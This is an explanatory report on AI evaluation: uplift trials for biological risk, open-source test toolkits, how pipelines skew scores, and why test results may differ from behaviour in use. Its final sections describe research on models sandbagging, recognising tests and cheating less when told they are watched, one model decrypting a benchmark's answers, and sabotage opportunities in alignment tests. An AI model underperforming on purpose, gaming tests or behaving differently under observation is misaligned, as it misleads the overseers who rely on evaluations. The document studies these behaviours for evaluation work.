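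The UK institute found a similar effect on written plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely with AI as with the internet alone to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. It also quotes the institute's finding that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Measuring how much AI contributes to such successes requires a control group, because 55% of novices in the Cambridge trial grew cells without AI.

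### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. With 5% and 10%, this gives

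n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

or about 860 people in total. If each of them attended 39 four-hour sessions, as in Cambridge, the trial would need more than 130,000 hours of supervised laboratory time.

The number depends heavily on how often people succeed without help:

| Without the model | With the model | Power | False-alarm rate | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 5% | 80 |
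| 5% | 10% | 80% | 5% | 430 |
| 5% | 10% | 95% | 5% | 715 |
| 5% | 10% | 80% | 0.5% | 730 |
| 5% | 25% | 95% | 5% | 75 |

Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, close to the first row. The actual control rate was 6.6%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

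The last row shows why the trial is still informative. A group of about 75 is large enough to detect a fivefold uplift from a 5% base, and the trial's interval excludes an uplift that large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests why that matters, since its forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in some future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

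Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from 2026, recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that a missed danger in this field is worse than a false alarm, and recommends 95% power with the usual 5% significance threshold. Meeting both standards would take about 1,090 people per group in the 5% and 10% example.

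The second argument is stronger for deciding whether to add safeguards, since an unnecessary filter does less damage than a missed weapon risk. In either case, "no significant difference" is a poor summary. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes choosing the largest tolerable uplift in advance and testing whether the result is safely below it. The Cambridge trial would pass if that limit were fivefold but fail if it were twofold.

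The Los Alamos team's rule of thumb is that the group with AI should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance calls for 100 people. But the link between persistence and sample size is loose. Even if the aim is to catch successes that occur 1% of the time, as the team reasons, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of seeing one.

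Measuring partial progress is a cheaper way to learn more from each participant. The Los Alamos team recommends dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers could then compare success on each segment, provided they preregister those comparisons.

### When the control group uses AI

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. From the interviews, the paper lists nine common problems and nine remedies. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the list may miss problems that arise inside companies.

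Participants in the control group may cheat by using AI. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the model group, the control group's success rate in the 5% and 10% example rises to 6%, and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to four. The trial then needs about 720 people per group instead of 430.

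The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, network blocks, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty for participants who admit to cheating. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for study assistance. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

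A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks an hourly rate, which removed that reason to cheat but also some of the pressure to do well.

"Internet only" is also becoming an artificial condition, because search engines now include AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group how to avoid these summaries. For a company about to release a model, the more relevant comparison may be with models that anyone can already use. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial of this kind by Beam's developer, Reflection, in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3.

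That comparison can show whether Beam adds risk, although 20 people are too few to show it reliably. Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A trial without an internet-only group can't establish that, unless both groups' plans were plainly useless. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a steady rise in how much the models help. If each of five successive models gave 20% more help than the one before, every trial might report a small change, but the fifth model would give about two and a half times as much help as the original.

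### Ageing models and inexperienced users

Trials take so long that the models they test are often out of date when the results appear. Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after its last session. Companies have since replaced the models tested in all three biology studies, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Models can also change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The 2026 guidelines advise researchers to fix the model version for the whole study. This makes the result easier to interpret but means that the study tests an older model. Active Site instead gave participants GPT-5 on the 28th day, so its trial measured access to whatever the leading companies offered that summer, which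 is closer to an attacker's situation.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers could then reserve full trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. Fitting the formula requires many comparable trials, however, and few exist. The Cambridge result is also a reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict laboratory success well.

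One of the Cambridge trial's co-authors would prefer regular trials, ideally every six months, to check what benchmarks mean in practice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says the main obstacle is a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can run day-to-day operations, rather than a lack of money. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

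Participants' skill with AI can also affect uplift. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, and more among the same people six months later. The interviewees recommended measuring this skill and balancing it between the groups, or training everyone first. The 2026 guidelines call for reporting results separately by AI experience.

Active Site gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of those given access to models never uploaded a photograph to them. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

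How much training participants should get depends on the question the study is meant to answer. A trial with ordinary novices estimates what people can do with a model now. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to know what people could do with it in three years, when they have had more practice. One trial can't estimate both unless it includes a group of well-trained users.

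### Limits on what researchers can test

Every stand-in task leaves out part of the danger. The Los Alamos team says that even a novice's likely mistakes must not create a hazard, which excludes many of the steps that would be most informative. A stand-in task also covers only one pathway, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

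*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking stand-in tasks against each other. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as the skills they require, then test whether performance on one task predicts performance on similar ones. The paper suggests that an adequate standard might be, for example, that the prediction explains more than a quarter of the variation. That could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained, and the dangerous task itself would remain untested.

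Participants are stand-ins too, since researchers can't recruit terrorists. They use students and employees, who may be less determined and have less time. Most trials also study novices, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, who are far fewer than novices but need much less help to become dangerous.

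Secrecy makes the evidence harder to use. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were unlikely ever to be published, and one practitioner complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of where novices got stuck would help an attacker. The interviewees suggested giving full details to vetted readers and a summary to everyone else.

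The 2026 guidelines give researchers a template sentence for reporting who took part, which AI they had, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, and over what period. For the Cambridge trial, the completed sentence might read, "Among novices, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6." A shorter summary such as "AI doesn't help novices" would be easier to remember but could mislead readers about what the trial measured.

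### Trials of attack planning

Earlier trials tested plans instead of practical work. In 2024, RAND compared 15 small teams planning a biological attack, some using language models and the internet and others using only the internet, and found no significant difference between their plans. OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 the same year with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild benefit, which was no longer significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

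Both summaries come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reports Amazon's much larger trial of one of its own models before release. The trial divided 527 non-experts among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned with only the internet, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.

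Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a score improved significantly, by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

The biological result is reassuring, but the test used a strict definition of material uplift. A model that helped people write plans from scratch but didn't help them revise one would count as giving no material uplift, although an attacker may need only the first kind of help. The scores are also opinions about plans that nobody carried out. For biological plans made with the model's help, technical experts put the average chance of successfully releasing the agent at 7%, while specialists in terrorism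 and security put it at 25%.

### Hacking and persuasion

Uplift trials in hacking can come closer to the real task, because researchers can build a network for participants to attack. But an artificial network may leave out much of what makes real ones hard to attack. One practitioner running a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that if the environment isn't realistic, nobody should care about the uplift measured in it.

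Persuasion is easier to study at scale because researchers can measure the outcome directly, by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. The UK institute published a persuasion study in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants, according to Longterm Wiki. A trial of that size with two equal groups could detect a shift of about one percentage point in a yes-or-no opinion. Such a study measures the model's effect on its audience. To find out whether AI makes a human propagandist more effective, researchers would instead have to give the model to some propagandists but not others and compare how many people each group persuaded.

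## Open-source toolkits

A toolkit sends prompts to the model, runs the commands it outputs, scores the results and keeps a record, so testers write only the parts specific to their test. More than two dozen such programs exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. IBM calls them "harnesses", but Bisconti and colleagues use that word for the scaffold around an agent.

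### One test in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. Inspect now offers over 200 ready-made evaluations, and its documentation includes a capture-the-flag test that uses all the toolkit's main parts.

The dataset is a list of hacking challenges, each with an instruction for the agent and the flag it has to find. The solver is whatever produces an answer. For a quiz, it can be a single request to the model, but here it is a scaffold that lets the model work in a loop. The model's tools run shell commands and Python code inside the sandbox, in this case an isolated Docker container. The scorer looks for the flag in the submitted answer, and the log records the whole exchange. In outline:

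```
for each challenge in the dataset:
    start a sandbox and copy in the challenge's files
    conversation = [agent's instructions, challenge]
    wrong_answers = 0
    while wrong_answers < 3 and conversation has under 30 messages:
        reply = model's response to the conversation
        add reply to conversation
        if reply requests a command:
            run it in the sandbox; add the output to conversation
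        if reply submits an answer:
            if the answer contains the flag: mark correct; stop
            otherwise: wrong_answers = wrong_answers + 1
    save the conversation and the score in the log
report the share of challenges marked correct
```

The tester writes only about twenty lines of code, because Inspect supplies the loop, the sandbox and the log. The tester can switch models by changing one setting in the command that starts the run.

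Small choices in those twenty lines affect the score. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would score 66% if given three independent attempts. The 30-message limit leaves room for roughly 14 commands, since each command uses one message for the request and one for the output. The scorer also accepts any answer that contains the flag, so an agent could pass by submitting a long list of guesses.

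Inspect works with several kinds of sandbox. AISI built its own sandboxing plugins because existing products were limited. Some, for example, ran Python safely but blocked access to files or the internet. A sandbox can't protect outsiders if testers give it an open internet connection, as AISI's July incident showed.

### Toolkits for other jobs

EleutherAI, an open research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs large numbers of benchmarks on language models. Its developers built it in 2021 after struggling to reproduce published results, according to *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024). Stanford's HELM also runs suites of benchmarks, including the HELM Safety ranking. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that both toolkits were still widely used in May 2026.

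Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines ready-made benchmarks with tools for red teaming. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended such software because it reduces coding errors and makes results easier to repeat.

Other toolkits generate the test material. PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, automates red teaming. It can rewrite a harmful request in many ways, send each version to a model and score the replies. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, tests a model's behaviour in invented situations. The tester describes a situation in a few sentences, one model plays the users and simulates the tools, and another grades the conversation. Testers can explore a new concern quickly this way, but two runs may produce different conversations, so small differences between models are harder to interpret than on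 a fixed benchmark.

### One model, three scores

Li, Fan and Zhuang ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three toolkits. They kept the basic settings the same, with 300 questions per benchmark, no worked examples and no randomness in word choice.

| Benchmark | LM Evaluation Harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoids popular falsehoods) | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
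| BBQ (avoids social stereotypes) | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% |

The main known cause of the different scores is that the toolkits define the model's "answer" differently. On TruthfulQA, the LM Evaluation Harness calculated the probability the model assigned to the full text of each possible answer and picked the most probable. Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM joined the question and the options into one text before ranking the options. The toolkits also formatted the prompts differently, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

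Each toolkit drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling chance can't explain the largest gaps between their scores. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight points, and the widest gap on TruthfulQA is nearly 22. The six-point gap between HELM and Inspect on that test could be due to chance. Neither of those two toolkits consistently produces higher scores, since HELM's score was lower than Inspect's on TruthfulQA but much higher on BBQ.

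The experiment used old versions of the software, including an August 2024 release of Inspect, so the exact gaps may have changed. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* had reported the same problem earlier, when different versions of the general knowledge test MMLU gave widely different scores and changed the models' ranking.

Model rankings can also change within a single toolkit, because testers still have to choose settings. Li, Fan and Zhuang compared three small models in their own software, using up to 48 combinations of prompt, randomness, number of worked examples and scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, they could get all six possible rankings of the three models by changing the settings. With only the more standard settings, they could still get five.

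A company could therefore choose the settings that rank its model first, publish them in full, and mislead readers without saying anything false. Publishing the settings lets others repeat the test, but only fixing them in advance prevents this kind of selection. The problem may be smaller with larger models on some benchmarks. When Li, Fan and Zhuang tested larger versions of two of the models on a narrow group of settings, the spread of scores nearly disappeared on XSTest but remained large on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

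### Settings that break a test

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) checked the software behind eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on them. The software for one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so it never got to give an answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before marking the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

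Changing the rules for finding the answer in a reply shifted the scores of eight models by as much as 79.7 points, but the median change was only 1.3. A tester could therefore use a flawed rule for months without noticing, then get a very wrong score for a new model that formats its answers differently. When Berriche and colleagues applied one consistent set of rules to all the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Their rules also involve choices, such as using a language model as the grader, so the new rankings are not necessarily correct.

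Failures like the one in RedSage-Bench are especially dangerous in safety testing because they tend to make a model look safer than it is. A blank reply counts as a wrong answer on a test of hacking knowledge, so the model looks less capable. It may also count as a success for the safeguards on a test of harmful requests, since it contains nothing harmful.

Some problems come from outside the toolkit. Open models often run on other companies' servers, and Epoch AI found that the choice of provider caused more variation in results than anything else it examined. Some providers cut replies short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as failures for this experiment. One provider didn't receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

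By comparison, changing the prompt and the amount of randomness made little difference for one reasoning model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Memory limits can affect an agent's test results. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. The agent succeeded more often when it had more spare resources. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

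### Official advice on running tests

NIST took comments on its January draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The international network's July guidance builds on that draft, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. NIST (2026) also says its AI centre hosted the network's December 2025 meeting on automated evaluations and contributed to the consensus that emerged.

Both documents begin with the purpose of the test, which determines the protocol: the questions, the wording of the prompts, how the model is queried and how its answers are scored. The network advises grading every model the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. This is sensible, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Using different prompts also makes it easier to favour one model, so testers should spend similar effort on each.

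Testers should record the settings that affect the answers, including randomness, reasoning effort, the provider, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards are on. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary with how the provider groups requests.

They should also run the test several times to measure how much the results vary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST is too inclined to treat repeated runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and recommends making them a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task.

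If a tester has enough questions but can only do 1,000 runs, asking 1,000 different questions usually gives a more precise average than asking 200 questions five times each. Repeating questions is more useful when the pattern of failures matters, as it does for agents.

The network recommends starting with small runs and reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, before paying for the full test. The answer key needs checking as well. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between models and the key to pick out suspicious questions, and an automated check of 998 of them found 238 errors in the key. The check covered only suspicious questions, so this error rate does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

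Another of the network's checks is to compare early results with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large gaps. This would probably catch a faulty provider, but it could also make an independent test less independent. A tester who looks for bugs only when a score is lower than the developer's, and stops when the two match, will tend to confirm the developer's figure. Testers should examine surprisingly good agreement as closely as large gaps, at least when a release decision depends on the result.

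The network wants testers to keep full logs of the tested model and the grader for each run, along with the model version, provider, prompts, settings and exact code version. It also wants them to label each run as debugging, development or final. Without those labels, nobody can tell whether the published score came from the planned test or from the best of several trial runs. NIST's draft also encourages testers to release transcripts, which would let outsiders look for problems that the final score doesn't show.

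### Checking an automatic grader

One of Inspect's standard graders asks a language model whether a reply matches the reference answer. By default, it uses the model under test. If testers compare two models without changing this, each model grades its own replies and the scores come from two different graders. Testers should name a separate grader in any comparison, and Inspect's tutorial shows how to do this in the command.

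A separate grader's scores still need to be checked against human judgments. RAND warns that language models used as graders can be biased and disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

A grader's overall rate of agreement with human labels is a poor measure when harmful replies are rare. If 2% of replies are harmful, a grader that calls everything harmless agrees with perfect human labels 98% of the time but misses every harmful one. Testers should therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately, as FAR.AI did when it found that its grader missed a third of the real successes in biology. At that 2% rate, a random sample of 200 replies would contain only about four harmful ones, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. Testers can add replies that seem likely to be harmful, as long as they account for this when they estimate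 the overall rate.

The network also suggests prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = automatic rate on all replies + (human rate − automatic rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose a grader marks 10% of 10,000 replies as harmful. People label a separate random sample of 500 replies and find that 12% are harmful, while the grader marks 9% of the same sample. The corrected rate is 10% + (12% − 9%), or 13%. If the grader missed 20 harmful replies in the sample and raised five false alarms, the margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with nearly three using the 500 human labels alone. A more accurate grader would reduce the margin further, while a poor one would offer almost no improvement over the human labels.

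The correction is only as good as the human labels, and in biology those labels have to come from specialists, as they do in red teaming. A small evaluator may be able to afford the software and computing but not the experts' time.

### Gains and risks for small evaluators

Shared toolkits greatly reduce the programming needed to run a test. A university group can run many of the same public benchmarks as a government institute, and others can use the group's logs and settings to repeat its work. Epoch AI runs its evaluations on Inspect, which suggests that even specialist evaluators may see little reason to build everything themselves.

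Because this software is shared, one bug can affect many results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists at least 11 releases of Inspect in October 2026. One fixed two scorers that gave full marks when simplifying the text left the expected answer blank. It also fixed a fault that, when Inspect ran models through Hugging Face's software, could send simultaneous requests for different models to the first one. Someone comparing two models this way might have tested one of them twice. According to the entry for another October release, scores on some tests with images may change on a rerun.

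A bug in one team's private code damages only that team's results, but if ten teams use the same faulty scorer, their matching scores can look like replication. However, a popular toolkit also has more people looking for bugs, and users can learn from a public changelog which results to check. Shared software is probably safer overall, provided that testers record the version they used. For a result that could delay or permit a model's release, repeating the test in a second toolkit is worth the extra work, although the two scores may differ for reasons other than a bug.

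Ready-made tests also add to the tendency to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A tester can start a multiple-choice biology test with one command, but checking whether a model's advice would rescue a failed experiment requires specialists and possibly a laboratory. In four of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues examined, over 95% of the questions mainly tested knowledge, although real attacks also involve analysis and action. Public tests are also more likely to end up in training data, so a small evaluator that relies on them may be measuring what the model has memorised.

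The network does not say which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should follow first. Reading transcripts is a strong candidate because it costs almost nothing and catches several kinds of error. If a fault affects 10% of replies, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one affected reply. The fault that lowered Qwen3.6's score by almost 86 points would probably have been obvious within the first few replies.

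## Why test results may not match behaviour in use

A tester can run the test software correctly and still publish a misleading score. The tester may not have brought out the model's full ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently than it does with customers. All three problems can occur in every test format, but they affect some much more than others.

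### Weak elicitation

A clearer prompt can raise a model's score by specifying the form of the answer or reducing refusals. Tools can handle steps that models do badly, such as long calculations. Fine-tuning on correct examples can reveal a skill that prompting doesn't. More computation lets the model reason for longer or make several attempts.

The benefit of extra attempts depends on how testers combine them. This table assumes five independent attempts at a question with two possible answers:

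| Chance of a right answer per attempt | Average score | Majority of five are right | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 92% |

Taking the majority answer helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the others. The last column applies to attackers who can check each answer, such as a hacker who can see whether a program works. A novice in a laboratory may not know the advice was wrong until the experiment fails, so the average score is a better guide in that case.

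Even the wording of a question can change a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which was which. The score was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 hardly gained, because the old questions already suited it. A comparison that uses one prompt for all models can therefore partly measure how well the prompt suits each model.

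The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends treating elicitation as an experiment. Testers should record each change to the prompt or settings, why they made it and what effect it had, even if they later discard it. To measure typical performance instead of maximum ability, they should choose settings that resemble those in ordinary use.

The network calls tuning prompts on the same questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its three-way split of the questions prevents this but leaves fewer questions for the final score. A tester who keeps 50 of 200 questions for that score will have a margin of error twice as wide as with all 200. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large set can tune on a smaller share.

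Weak elicitation affects agent evaluations most, because testers must choose a scaffold, tools and a computing budget as well as a prompt. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. Weak elicitation also affects capability benchmarks, but less. In human uplift studies, poor elicitation by novices is part of what researchers want to measure.

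### Sandbagging

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models' scores fell on those tests but held up on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password.

These experiments show that models can underperform selectively when people tell or train them to. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 leading systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding predates the current models.

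*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions. The other team tried to identify the sandbaggers by studying the models' outputs, examining their internal workings or training them further.

Further training on just one correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance, while changing the prompt did not do so reliably. One example is probably too little to teach a complex skill from scratch, so the model must already have had most of the recovered ability.

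However, the training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging. An honest model might improve because it learns the expected format or something new about the task. A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was hiding an ability. For example, if one model in 20 sandbagged, and training raised the scores of every sandbagger and a fifth of the honest models, only about 21% of the models that improved would be sandbaggers.

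This inflation is often less of a problem when judging risk. If attackers could download the model and fine-tune it, the score after training is the relevant one, whatever the reason for the increase. That score is less relevant for a closed model whose users can't change its weights. The method also requires someone to write a correct demonstration, which is difficult and perhaps unsafe for a dangerous task, and impossible for a task that nobody has solved.

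Sandbagging does the most damage to static benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and agent tests of dangerous abilities, because low scores on these are reassuring. Item response methods can flag some suspicious answer patterns on benchmarks. To appear safe in a refusal test, a model would refuse, which changes its conduct rather than hiding an ability. To sandbag an uplift study, a model would have to give poor help to many different people, perhaps for weeks.

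### Why failure doesn't prove that an ability is absent

A success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, bad luck or sandbagging.

Failure can still make an ability less likely. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *d* be the chance that the test would reveal it if it were there. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

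*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)]

If *q* is 50% and the test reveals the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 9%. If the test reveals it only half the time, the probability is 33%. The probability falls to zero only if the test always reveals the ability, and no tester can be certain that it does.

If an agent fails three different tests that would each reveal the ability half the time, the probability that it has the ability falls to 11%, provided the tests miss it for unrelated reasons. Repeating one test three times may add almost nothing, because an agent that failed for lack of a web browser will probably fail again without one. A tester who wants to argue that an ability is absent should therefore vary the prompts, tools and training instead of just collecting more failures.

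Success on a test is conclusive only if the model used the ability that the test is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. This shows impressive ability, but not how well the model finds information on the web.

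Tests of conduct also cover only some of the circumstances a model may meet in use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms. They treat the lack of confirmed sabotage as initial evidence in the models' favour, because a model might sabotage research only in circumstances that the tests didn't include.

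### How researchers measure test recognition

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions being tested. A second language model searches the first model's reasoning and replies for such comments, and people check some of what it finds. In the same sabotage tests, when the models could reason before answering, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. These figures include passing and hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

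UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, gives the latest figure, which is much higher. In the tests it covers, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a result also reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The jump from 17% to 96% can't show how much models have changed, because considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, and the tests differed from those for Opus 4.5.

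Models can also become less likely to say that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said so in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the rate at which models mention being tested is a lower bound on how often they recognise a test. The recorded rate also depends on what testers can see. Souly and colleagues recorded a rate of zero for GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. The international network therefore advises testers to report any such mentions alongside the results, and not to treat their absence as proof that the model was unaware of the test.

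Another approach measures how accurately models distinguish tests from real use when someone asks them. In EvalDetectBench, a model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Its score for that transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test, so four answers out of five give 0.8. The researchers used 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The AUROC for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's closed models, the newest did best:

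| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those written by other models, an unexpected effect that the researchers had to correct for. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores on the real transcripts. A study that took most of its real transcripts from one company's models could therefore rank the models wrongly.

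A high AUROC shows what a model can do when prompted, which may differ from what it does unprompted. Similarly, a person might spot a hidden camera when asked to look for one but walk past it on an ordinary day.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that such probes could separate tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe may be detecting a difference in style that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

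### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Even if a model recognises every test, its results are usable as long as it behaves the same way in use. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model classifies its situation as a test and compare how it behaves.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a test that gave models an easy chance to cheat. The sentence told them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

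| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2's drop is large, but the experiment covers only one environment, and its author calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap. If both findings hold up, tests with obvious traps make this model look more honest than it is.

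Earlier experiments also suggest that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when researchers added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

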